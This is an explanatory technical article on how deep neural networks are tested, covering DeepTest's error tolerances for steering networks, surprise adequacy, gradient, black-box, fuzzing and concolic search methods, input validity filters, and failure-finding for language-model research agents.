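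However, 0.06 is probably the square root of the mean squared error. The ARiSE-Lab scripts that reproduce the networks' accuracy take the root and print it under the label "mse". *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) reports that the contest also scored its entries by root-mean-squared error. If 0.06 is the root, the mean squared error is 0.0036, and the permitted deviation at $\lambda = 5$ is only 0.13, or 3.4 degrees.

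The paper does not specify which value the oracle used, so the table below gives both tolerances for Chauffeur. The conversion to degrees is based on the paper's description, because those scripts use the recorded angles without dividing them by 25. The counts are for all three networks together.

| $\lambda$ | Tolerance if 0.06 is the root | Tolerance if 0.06 is the square | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
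|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5° | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2.6° | 10.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 3.4° | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 4.7° | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 removes 23,061 of the reports for simple changes. Many of those were probably false positives, since the steering was only slightly off. But wherever the angle was unsafe, removing the report creates a false negative.

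The test is more lenient for a less accurate network, because the tolerance is a multiple of the network's own error. The paper lists an error of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. If these are also root-mean-square errors, the tolerances at $\lambda = 5$ are 2.8 and 5.6 degrees, so a deviation of 4 degrees counts as an error for Rambo but not for Epoch.

### What DeepTest reported

At $\lambda = 5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

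| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

The paper's body text swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree on the figures given here. Nearly two thirds of the errors come from the Rambo model in fog. One possible reason is that fog weakens the differences between consecutive images, which are Rambo's only input.

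The flagged pictures had an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for the originals. Tian and colleagues also checked the reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false positives. One was a picture shifted by 50 pixels along each axis, for which Epoch's output was safe. They describe this check as subjective and approximate, and they did not count the errors that the oracle missed.

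The team judged only 46 of the 820 reports from guided search to be false. This low rate is surprising because guided search can combine several changes in one picture, and the published script for Chauffeur allows rotations of up to 30 degrees. The paper notes that the correct steering angle is hard to define automatically after such a large rotation.

DeepTest applies a second rule to the simple changes to limit false positives. It ignores a transformation at a given setting if the network's mean squared error on the changed pictures differs from $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$. The 330 reports above are for $\epsilon = 0.03$, compared with 95 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 641 for $\epsilon = 0.05$.

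This filter can hide the worst failures. A large error after a change may mean that the correct steering angle has changed, as with a big rotation, or that the network handles the change badly, and the filter discards both cases. In a later experiment, Epoch's error was 0.10 on original pictures and 0.18 in fog. If the team had applied the filter to fog, even the loosest setting would have removed all of Epoch's fog pictures, along with the 135 errors. They exempted fog and rain because the correct angle should stay the same in any weather. It should also stay the same at any brightness, but the filter does apply there, so DeepTest could miss a network that failed badly on all very bright pictures.

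To reduce these errors, the team retrained Epoch with about two thirds of the fog and rain pictures added to its training data. Its error on the remaining third fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The test pictures came from the same recording as the added training pictures and used the same Photoshop effects, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

### From single pictures to a moving car

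DeepTest compares the network's steering angle with a recording of a human driving. The network never moves the car, so its choice of angle doesn't affect the next picture. Testers call this offline or open-loop testing. In online or closed-loop testing, a simulator or a real car carries out each decision, which affects the next picture. The tester can then use collisions or the car leaving the road as the oracle instead of comparing angles, as *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes.

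A deviation that DeepTest tolerates may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how long it lasts. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres per second, moves about 3 millimetres sideways if its front wheels point 3.4 degrees off course for a twentieth of a second. The network can correct this on the next picture. If the wheels stay at that angle, the car moves about a metre sideways after one second and about four metres after two. Recordings of good human driving contain few pictures taken from so far off course, so testing on them gives little evidence of whether the network would recover.

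Codevilla (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that a network with very low prediction error can be catastrophically bad at driving, while one with relatively high error may drive well. Including images from side-mounted cameras made prediction error match driving performance better than using the forward camera alone, possibly because the side images show the road roughly as it looks from a car that has drifted. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) concludes that, for networks that control steering, offline testing is less effective and misses many safety violations that online testing finds.

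More recent work takes the same view. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, calls open-loop evaluation insufficient and compares how whole systems drive in simulation with and without an attack. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of practitioners' needs, professionals argued that open-loop tests suit single components, such as object recognition, while closed-loop tests are crucial for testing decisions in changing traffic. About 30% of participants stressed the lack of dynamic simulation.

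Some current benchmarks are only partly closed-loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, as essentially open-loop, because the system plans once from recorded pictures and nothing in the scene reacts. The second version adds artificial follow-up pictures that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with simulated traffic that responds to the car. Each attempt to find an error in a fully closed-loop test takes a whole simulated drive instead of one run of the network, so a search can make far fewer attempts with the same amount of computing.

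## How does surprise adequacy decide which inputs are worth testing?

Surprise adequacy is a score for how far a network's internal response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* because they expected a network to make more errors on inputs unlike its training data. The method ranks inputs that a tester already has, so that people can label the highest-scoring ones first. It does not create new pictures, as DeepXplore and DeepTest do.

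They also wanted a measure that works for one input at a time. Neuron coverage describes a set of tests, and an input that activates more neurons isn't obviously a better test. In their view, a good test set ranges from familiar inputs to quite surprising ones, but there is a limit to how surprising an input should be. For example, a traffic sign may surprise a network that classifies animals but is useless for testing it.

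### Two ways to measure surprise

Both versions of the score start from the activation trace $\alpha(x)$, the list of activations that input $x$ produces in a chosen set of neurons. For a layer of 128 neurons, the trace is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in 128-dimensional space. The tester runs the network on the training set, stores the traces, and measures how far a new trace lies from them.

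Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, or LSA, estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(x)$$

For a classifier, $T$ is the set of training inputs to which the network gives the same label as $x$. $K_H$ is a bell-shaped function whose width depends on $H$. The formula places one of these bells on each training trace and averages their heights at the new trace. This method is called kernel density estimation. A density of 0.01 gives a score of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. To keep the calculation manageable, Kim and colleagues used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose activations hardly varied.

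Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, is a ratio of two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

Here $x_a$ is the training input whose trace is nearest to that of $x$, among those the network gives the same label as $x$. The input $x_b$ is the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$, among training inputs with any other label. DSA needs classes, so it doesn't apply to networks that output a steering angle.

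Suppose the chosen layer of a toy digit classifier has two neurons. Two training images of a 4 have the traces (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two training images of a 9 have the traces (6, 5) and (7, 6). The network labels three new images "4". For each new image, the nearest trace of a 4 is (2, 2). The trace of a 9 nearest to (2, 2) is (6, 5), at a distance of 5.

| New image | Trace | Distance to (2, 2) | DSA |
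|---|---|---|---|
| A slanted 4 | (2, 3) | 1 | 0.2 |
| A smudged 4 | (2, 5) | 3 | 0.6 |
| A 9 that the network misreads | (2, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The smudged 4 has the highest score, although the network reads it correctly. The misread 9 has the lowest, because the network responds to it much as it does to an ordinary 4. A tester who labels the most surprising images first would therefore reach the 9, the only error, last. I made up these numbers to show the arithmetic, but the formula allows such a case because it uses the predicted label, not the correct one.

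Surprise coverage applies the score to a whole test set. The tester divides the range from 0 to an upper bound $U$ into $n$ equal buckets and calculates the share that contain at least one test's score:

$$\mathrm{SC}(X) = \frac{|\{b_i \mid \exists x \in X : \mathrm{SA}(x) \in b_i\}|}{n}$$

With $U = 2$ and four buckets, the scores 0.1 and 0.2 fall in the first bucket and 0.6 in the second, so the three images cover 50% of the buckets. Removing the misread 9 would leave coverage at 50%.

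The tester has to choose the upper bound $U$, because surprise has no maximum. For LSA, Kim and colleagues chose 2,000 for their MNIST network and 5 for Chauffeur, one of the steering networks that DeepTest examined. Their buckets start at 0, but LSA is negative when the density is greater than 1, so those inputs fall in no bucket. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), a larger re-evaluation, added a lower bound and used a range of −70 to 0 for Chauffeur.

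### Are surprising inputs harder?

The 2018 experiments used two classifiers, one with 99.31% accuracy on MNIST and one with 82.27% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and two steering networks, Chauffeur and Nvidia's Dave-2. For the classifiers, Kim and colleagues sorted the test images by surprise and measured accuracy on growing sets. Accuracy was lower on sets that included more surprising images. The re-evaluation found the same trend on ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.28 million photographs.

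For steering, the evidence comes from looking at the pictures. Among those that DeepTest had altered for Chauffeur, the ones with higher scores tended to be harder for a person to make out. But Kim and colleagues later noticed that some high-scoring pictures for Dave-2 were barely distorted and had only a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. So a picture can score high because it is unusual, even if it isn't difficult.

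Kim and colleagues also tested whether surprise separates adversarial inputs from ordinary test images. They altered 10,000 test images with each of five attacks, and trained a simple classifier to tell the altered images from the originals using only their surprise scores. They measured its success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Perfect separation gives 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a result below 50% means that ordinary inputs tend to get the higher ratings.

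| Attack | How it alters the image | DSA, all neurons, MNIST | DSA, all neurons, CIFAR-10 | LSA, last hidden layer, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | 98.34% | 76.81% | 93.29% |
| BIM-A | Several small steps, stopping at the first error | 99.38% | 72.93% | 81.70% |
| BIM-B | Several small steps, continuing past the first error | 96.97% | 71.66% | 86.73% |
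| JSMA | Changes to a few influential pixels | 97.10% | 88.96% | 94.45% |
| C&W | A search for a very small change that causes an error | 99.04% | 92.84% | 37.96% |

These figures measure how well surprise identifies altered images, not errors. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 1,770 of the 10,000 original test images, but these still count as ordinary in the experiment.

### An attack that looked ordinary

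At the MNIST network's last hidden layer, inputs from the C&W attack (named after Carlini and Wagner) tended to be less surprising than ordinary test images, as the last figure in the table shows. A tester who used LSA at that layer and labelled only the most surprising images would miss many of the C&W inputs.

The C&W images hardly changed surprise coverage either. When Kim and colleagues added 1,000 of them to a test set that already contained the other four kinds, likelihood-based coverage at the same layer rose from 61.9% to 62.0%, or one new bucket out of 1,000.

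Other choices would have worked, since LSA at the first layer gave 99.48% for the same attack and DSA at the last hidden layer 99.10%. But the tester would have to know in advance which layer suits the network's errors. On CIFAR-10, LSA at one late layer detected BIM-B almost perfectly, at 99.77%, and BIM-A hardly at all, at 51.86%. The two attacks take the same kind of steps and differ in when they stop, so LSA at this layer seems to detect images that an attack has pushed well past the point of error and miss those that have only just reached it.

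In the re-evaluation, 15 of 736 detection scores were below 50%. The deepest layer, which earlier work had assumed to be the most informative, gave the best result in only 17 of 57 comparisons.

Small settings also affect the ROC-AUC. Kim and colleagues repeated the C&W test on MNIST with different rules for dropping neurons whose activation hardly varies. The ROC-AUC was 64.45% with 111 of the layer's 128 neurons, 33.64% with 120, and 68.88% with all 128. The surprise scores may have changed less than these figures suggest, because the classifier can learn to treat either high or low surprise as the sign of an attack. With the direction reversed, 33.64% becomes 66.36%, which is between the other two results. If the direction was reversed in that test, some of the results above 50% may also come from adversarial inputs that were less surprising than ordinary ones.

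### The retraining result

The 2018 abstract reports that choosing retraining inputs by surprise can improve accuracy on adversarial inputs by up to 77.5%. This is a relative gain between two low accuracies. The MNIST network initially classified 11.65% of the FGSM images correctly. When Kim and colleagues retrained it on 100 adversarial images chosen at random from the lowest quarter of the DSA range, accuracy rose to 15.60%. When they instead used 100 images from the whole range, it rose to 27.69%, which is 77.5% more than 15.60% but only 12 percentage points higher. The preprint's running text gives the final accuracy as 28.69%, which would make the gain 84%, but the figure in its results table is consistent with the abstract.

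Choosing at random from the whole range also nearly ignores the score, since it leaves out only images beyond the upper bound. The comparison therefore suggests that retraining on unsurprising images alone works worse, but it gives little evidence that selecting by surprise beats selecting at random. Even the advantage over unsurprising images was inconsistent. When the team used LSA on the same attack, the whole range gave the lowest accuracy of the four ranges they tried, 23.70%. Across all 23 combinations of network, attack and score, the whole range was best in 13.

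The result for the same MNIST case was much weaker in the re-evaluation, where accuracy was 24.57% with the lowest quarter and 28.86% with the whole range. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, retraining slightly lowered accuracy on FGSM images whichever range the new images came from. Kim and colleagues now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining. They point out that a high score means the training data lacked similar inputs, but it doesn't mean that adding this one would help more than adding another.

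### How stable and how costly is the score?

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found 15 papers that had used the score in experiments. Several used it as a baseline that newer methods outperformed, though mostly at tasks such as ordering tests rather than judging whether a test set is adequate. It remains a common point of comparison. For example, *MetaSel* (2025), a method for choosing tests for fine-tuned networks, was compared with three versions of it.

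Weiss and colleagues also trained the same network design on MNIST 100 times, changing only the randomness in training. They confirmed that surprise can detect adversarial images, with an average ROC-AUC of 97% for DSA and 92% for LSA. For more realistic changes, such as altered contrast, the averages were 84% and 78%. But LSA's result on adversarial images varied from 88.2% to 96.3% across these networks. Weiss and colleagues recommend calculating LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. This evaluates the method more fairly, but a tester usually has to judge one network that is already trained.

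Different versions of the score can give different rankings of the same inputs. In the re-evaluation, the rank correlation between LSA and DSA was 0.86 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only 0.10 on CIFAR-10. Two testers using different versions could therefore rank the same CIFAR-10 images in almost unrelated orders.

Cost is another difficulty, since LSA and DSA compare each new trace with a large number of stored ones. Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, introduced a cheaper version for a project with Hyundai:

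$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha(x) - \mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (\alpha(x) - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training trace, and the covariance matrix $S$ describes how the traces spread around it. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training traces vary little in that direction. Once the tester has calculated $\mu$ and $S$, they no longer need the individual training traces. On ImageNet, preparation and scoring still took over four hours with the full training set. Using a tenth of the training images cut this to about 26 minutes, but the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.75 with the ranking from the full set.

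Hyundai's network assigns every pixel of a road picture to a class such as road or vehicle, so labelling is expensive. Kim, Ju and colleagues estimate from public prices that labelling one second of video costs roughly $300 to $600. By using surprise to predict performance on unlabelled pictures, they could save up to 50% of the cost and still evaluate the network with negligible inaccuracy. However, the savings come from leaving the less surprising pictures unlabelled, and these would include an error like the misread 9.

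### Surprise as the guide of a search

A search can also use the score to create inputs. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) did this in *SINVAD* with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on example images. One network compresses an image into a list of numbers (400 for MNIST digits), and the other turns such a list back into an image. Because the second network has learned from digits, most lists produce something that looks like a digit.

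The search starts from a random list and tries to reach a target level of surprise $t$. It adds a random amount to one number, generates the image, runs the network under test, and calculates

$$\mathrm{fitness} = |\mathrm{LSA}(x) - t|$$

If the fitness falls, the search keeps the change. It then moves to the next number. For example, with a target of 100, an image that scores 130 has a fitness of 30. The search would keep a change that brings the score to 85, because the fitness falls to 15, but reject one that brings the score to 60, because the fitness rises to 40.

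Kang and colleagues ran the same search directly on pixels for comparison. In their example, both searches came about equally close to the target, but the pixel search produced something like television static and the other produced a recognisable digit. The surprise score alone did not distinguish the two images. Reaching the target also doesn't mean the search has found an error, because the fitness function has no oracle to check whether the network's output is correct. Kang and colleagues used other fitness functions instead of surprise for their other experiments, such as finding images on which two networks disagree.

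### Surprise in language models

The original score is impractical for large language models. COINSE's *Clotho is accepted to FSE 2026* (2025), an announcement by the research group behind much of this work, gives two reasons. There is too much training data to compare an input with, and because the model learns to predict general text rather than do a particular task, it is unclear which parts of the data are relevant to that task.

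*Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each new input with inputs that the model is known to handle correctly. For a task such as correcting misspelt words, people check the model's answers to up to 500 inputs. Clotho takes the model's internal activations at the end of each prompt, before the model generates an answer, and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the activations from the inputs it answered correctly. The score for a new input is again minus the log of its density under this mixture.

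This experiment measured errors directly, unlike the earlier detection experiments. The score separated failing from passing inputs with an average ROC-AUC of 71.6% across eight tasks and three small open models. The rankings also helped find failures in GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, commercial models whose activations are not public. An average of 42.5 of the 100 highest-scoring inputs made these models fail, compared with 18.7 of 100 random inputs.

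In some cases the ranking was worse than chance. Yoon and colleagues used scores from the open model Mistral 7B to choose 500 inputs for GPT-4o mini on a task of repairing broken data files. They found an average of 7.9 failures, compared with 14.9 for random selection.

They also checked how many of the inputs on which the open model Llama 3.1 8B failed at least eight times out of ten would be flagged for testing. They combined Clotho with two measures of uncertainty that require the model's answers, and counted an input as flagged if any of the three ranked it in the top quarter. On a task of finding syntax errors in Python code, the three measures together flagged 55.7% of these inputs. None of them ranked the other 44.3% as worth testing first, even though the model usually failed on those inputs.

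## What other search methods are in use, and which inputs can each of them reach?

A search can find errors only among the inputs it can produce, and it can test very few of them in the time available. DeepXplore follows a gradient from a seed input, and DeepTest applies a series of edits to a photograph. Other tools change inputs in different ways and guide the search differently, so they miss different errors.

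### Gradient steps inside a small ball

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for adversarial inputs very close to a seed. It may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. Researchers call the set of all such images a ball, although it is really a cube. PGD repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and corrects the image after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

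$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted changes. If a step takes a pixel value outside its permitted range, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest edge of that range.

The two-input network from the first section should never have a negative output. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and steps of 0.05, two steps from the seed (0.80, 0.20) lead to (0.90, 0.10), where the output is exactly 0. A third step would reach the error at (0.95, 0.05), but the projection moves the point back to (0.90, 0.10). The search correctly reports no error in this ball, although there are errors just outside it.

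Flat regions are a problem again in larger balls. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the ball around (0.40, 0.40) contains errors, but the gradient at the seed is zero. Testers therefore restart PGD from random points in the ball. In this example, about one point in ten has a usable gradient, so 20 random starts will all fail about one time in eight.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that further gradient search would not find much worse errors. They add that this doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

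PGD also misses many harmless-looking changes because they alter some pixels by a large amount. For example, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some white pixels black, so the shifted image lies far outside the small ball around the original image that PGD searches.

### Searching with scores alone

Testers can't compute a gradient if the network runs on someone else's server and returns only its scores. A black-box search uses those scores instead, usually with a limited number of queries. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) searches the same kind of ball as PGD. For each pixel, it tries the lowest and highest permitted values to find which brings the network closer to a wrong label. It then sets all the pixels to those values at once and repeats the process from the new image.

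The method repeats because real networks are only roughly linear over small distances. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, one pass would find the lowest score in the whole ball, and a failed pass would prove that the ball contained no error.

DeepSearch changes groups of neighbouring pixels together because changing them individually takes at least one query per pixel value in each pass, which can mean over 150,000 queries for one colour picture. In the basic version for two classes, every image it checks for an error has each pixel at one end of its range, so it would miss an error that occurs only at intermediate values.

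### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzers make random changes and build on those that produce new behaviour. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the method to neural networks:

1. Pick an input from a queue, which at first holds the seeds.
2. Change it at random, for example by adding noise.
3. Run the network, and save the input if the oracle reports an error.
4. Add the input to the queue if the network's activations are far enough from all those stored so far.

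Unlike DeepTest, this loop checks every input for errors, including those that add no coverage.

Fuzzing can find errors for which no gradient exists. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number" instead of a score. No MNIST image triggered the fault. The fuzzer TensorFuzz found it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten of its runs, each with 100,000 samples. There is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number", so a gradient search would have no quantity to optimize.

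TensorFuzz also compared a classifier with a copy whose numbers were rounded from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for about 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed. Nobody knows whether such images existed near the other 30%.

DeepHunter, which Xie, Chen and colleagues describe in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, replaces raw noise with eight kinds of image edit. It can change contrast, brightness, blur and noise repeatedly, but it allows only one shift, rotation, shear or change of scale per image, because repeated geometric edits often made images invalid. It therefore cannot both tilt a digit and move it off-centre, although people often write digits that way.

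DeepHunter also changes how the fuzzer picks its next input. The more often the fuzzer has used an input, the less likely it is to pick it again. In 2,000 rounds on a small digit classifier, the fuzzer found 2,096 errors with this rule, 680 with TensorFuzz's preference for recent inputs, and 390 without coverage guidance.

### Seeds that never get a turn

A preference for recent inputs can leave most seeds untouched. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compared three selection rules, each with seven coverage measures, on four image datasets, which makes 84 configurations. Every correctly classified test image served as a seed, and each run lasted 15,000 rounds. They then counted the seeds that had led to at least one misclassified image:

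| Selection rule | How it picks the next input | Seeds that led to a find |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | At random from the five newest inputs and one drawn from the whole queue | 6.99% |
| DeepHunter | Less often the more it has used an input | 64.61% |
| Equalized Sampling (their own) | Skips an input once its original seed has had about 100 turns | 77.58% |

TensorFuzz's rule picks from the whole queue only about one time in six, or some 2,500 times in 15,000 rounds. The house-number dataset SVHN supplied 24,166 seeds, so about nine in ten can't have been mutated even once. Vekariya and colleagues also estimate that roughly 90% of seeds were never mutated.

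On CIFAR-100, with the same image edits, the fuzzer found errors from 10.3% of seeds using TensorFuzz's rule and from up to 99.4% using Equalized Sampling. So for nearly nine in ten seeds, TensorFuzz's rule missed errors that those edits could reach. These misses resulted from how the fuzzer spent its time and are almost no evidence about the network.

Even the best rule found no errors from half of the SVHN seeds. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of these seeds fail to trigger new coverage. But if each round picks one input, 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62% of the seeds, so many of the seeds without errors were probably never tried. A tester who reports that a seed produced no error should also report how many times it was tried.

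The choice of coverage measure hardly affected these shares but greatly affected the running time, which averaged about two hours per run for the fastest measure and more than two days for the slowest.

### Solving for the next input

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") calculates an input that will have a chosen effect inside the network. It uses the fact that a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once one fixes which neurons are on and which are off. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built the tool DeepConcolic on this idea:

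1. Choose a coverage requirement that no test meets yet, such as "this neuron is on".
2. Run the existing tests and take the one that comes closest to meeting it.
3. Solve for a nearby input that does meet it.
4. Reject the new input if it is too far from the original. Otherwise, report an error if the network labels the two differently.

DeepConcolic can start from a single seed. In the two-input example, it could escape from (0.40, 0.40), where the gradient search got stuck. If the neuron's activation must be at least 0.02, then $x_1 - x_2$ must be at least 0.52, and the solver's smallest equal change to both inputs gives (0.66, 0.14). This input turns the neuron on, but the network's output there is 0.28, which is acceptable. Errors begin only when the activation exceeds 0.30, and a search for coverage can stop before reaching that level.

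Solving for every combination of on and off neurons is impractical, because a network with only 52 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{52}$ combinations, or about 4.5 quadrillion. The solver also restricts how testers can define a small change. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), DeepConcolic's linear solvers work only with a limit on the largest change to any one input number. A limit on the number of changed pixels needs a different optimiser.

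### Evolving a description of the input

Some tools change a description of the input, and a program then draws the input from it. For instance, a digit can be described as a set of curves with movable control points, and a road as a line through a few points. Moving a control point changes the digit's shape rather than speckling its pixels.

*DeepHyperion* (2021) presents an evolutionary search that keeps a map of test inputs. The tester chooses the map's axes, such as how bold and how broken the strokes of a digit are. Each cell holds the input with that combination of features that came closest to making the network misbehave. For example, if the cell for bold, unbroken digits holds a 5 that the network gives a 30% probability of being some other digit, a mutated 5 in the same cell replaces it if that probability is 45%. A thin, broken 5 at only 5% is also kept if its cell is empty. This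 prevents the search from focusing only on one easy kind of error.

A cell may be empty when the search ends because no digit has those features or because the search never produced one. A full cell can also hide errors, because it keeps only one input.

DeepJanus, the tool in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), collects pairs of similar inputs that make the system behave differently. It tries to keep the pairs far apart, so that together they trace the border between inputs the system handles and inputs it doesn't. DeepJanus creates inputs by changing a description of them, so it can reach only inputs that the description can represent. If the description contains only curves, for example, the search can't produce a coffee stain.

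### Searching a generator's latent space

An image generator can replace a hand-written description. SINVAD, described earlier, does this by changing an image's latent code, the list of numbers from which the generator produces the image. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses a tool called Mimicry to search the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a more powerful generator. Mimicry mixes the code for one class with the code for a rival class, and uses a binary search to find the smallest share of the rival that changes the label the network assigns.

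Binary search halves the remaining range at each step, which works well if the label changes only once. Suppose the network mislabels a 4 when the rival's share is between 30% and 35%, labels it correctly from there up to 70%, and mislabels it above 70%. The search tests 50%, gets the correct label, discards everything below 50%, and never reaches the first error.

Merabishvili and colleagues also studied how far to pull each code $w$ toward the average code $\bar w$:

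$$w' = \bar w + \psi(w - \bar w)$$

A smaller $\psi$ pulls codes closer to the average, which gives more typical images. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 generated pairs as valid with no pull ($\psi = 1$) and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. But the accepted images became more alike, and their average perceptual distance fell from 0.194 to 0.152. A generator already tends to leave out things that were rare in its training data, and pulling codes toward the average leaves out more of them.

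### Meaningless inputs, and the cost of removing them

The more freely a search can change an input, the more often it produces inputs that no longer have a right answer. FuzzInsight, for example, sets no strict limit on how much an image may differ from its seed, so some of the errors it finds may be false positives. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks, with 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of the accepted inputs no longer had the expected label. If a 4 has turned into a 9, it is still a valid digit, but an oracle that still uses the label 4 will count the network's correct answer of 9 as an error.

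Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined other tools with a different validity check and found a much higher rate of invalid inputs. On average, 42% of the tests from DeepXplore, DeepConcolic and DLFuzz were invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic. Invalid images also raised coverage, in one case increasing DeepXplore's neuron coverage from 69.2% to 80.8%.

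Dola and colleagues judged validity with a variational autoencoder, the kind of generator that SINVAD uses. The autoencoder estimates how probable an image is, given the training data, and their filter rejects images whose estimated probability is below a threshold. For digits, they chose the threshold that best separated MNIST from pictures of clothing.

This filter rejects some valid inputs and accepts some invalid ones. On ordinary test data, it rejected 0.3% of real MNIST digits and 2.4% of real house numbers, which would be about 600 of the 26,032 house-number test images. It accepted 1.42% of the clothing pictures as digits and 6.19% of the unrelated photographs used as invalid house numbers.

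The filter would probably discard more real failures than those rates suggest. It gives a low probability to images that have few similar examples in the training data, and a network is most likely to fail on those same images. For all four digit classifiers, the filter rejected more than 90% of the images that DeepXplore had made by covering part of a digit. Many may have been unreadable, but a label can cover part of a digit in real life, and a filter trained without such images will tend to reject them whether or not a person can read them. It would be safer to have people look at a sample of the rejected images before discarding the rest.

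Dola and colleagues also added the probability estimate to DeepXplore's objective, so the search favors likely images. DeepXplore then produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST, where "valid" again means the autoencoder accepts them. This saves effort, but it steers the search away from unusual inputs from the start.

### Language models and agents

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The number of changed characters is also a poor measure of whether the answer should stay the same, because changing one letter may do nothing while adding "not" reverses a sentence. Odena and Goodfellow tested a small network trained to write like Shakespeare. They deleted, added or replaced single characters in its opening text and looked for ten words that it should not produce. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the network to produce six of them, while random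 search got it to produce one.

That test had an easy oracle, since a program can look for a word. It is harder to decide whether a long answer is correct, and testers often use another language model to judge it. Agents add a further difficulty because they work over many steps, each of which depends on earlier results. An error in the final answer may have begun with a badly worded search query twenty steps before.

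Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, tested systems that research a question on the web. They first examined 384 failed runs by hand to learn where such systems go wrong, and turned what they found into nine rules for rewriting text. The search then works as follows:

1. Keep only questions that the system answers correctly in three separate runs.
2. Choose either the question or a search query that the system wrote along the way.
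3. Have a language model rewrite it by one of the rules, for example by replacing a name with an indirect description, and check the facts online.
4. Run the system on the new question, or resume the old run from the changed query.
5. Have a language model compare the answer with the known correct one. A wrong answer counts as a failure.
6. If the answer is right, keep the rewritten text for further changes when the run was longer than earlier comparable ones.

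EMBERS ran for 24 hours on each of 16 combinations of software, model and dataset, and found 8,340 inputs in total that led to failures. Li and colleagues examined only one combination seed by seed, and 89 of its 90 seeds led to at least one failure.

Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the systems can answer the same question differently each time and EMBERS runs each rewritten input only once. A single pass is weak evidence for the same reason. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time, but will still fail one in five later runs of the same wording. Running the original question again alongside each rewritten one would separate the effect of the rewriting from this background failure rate.

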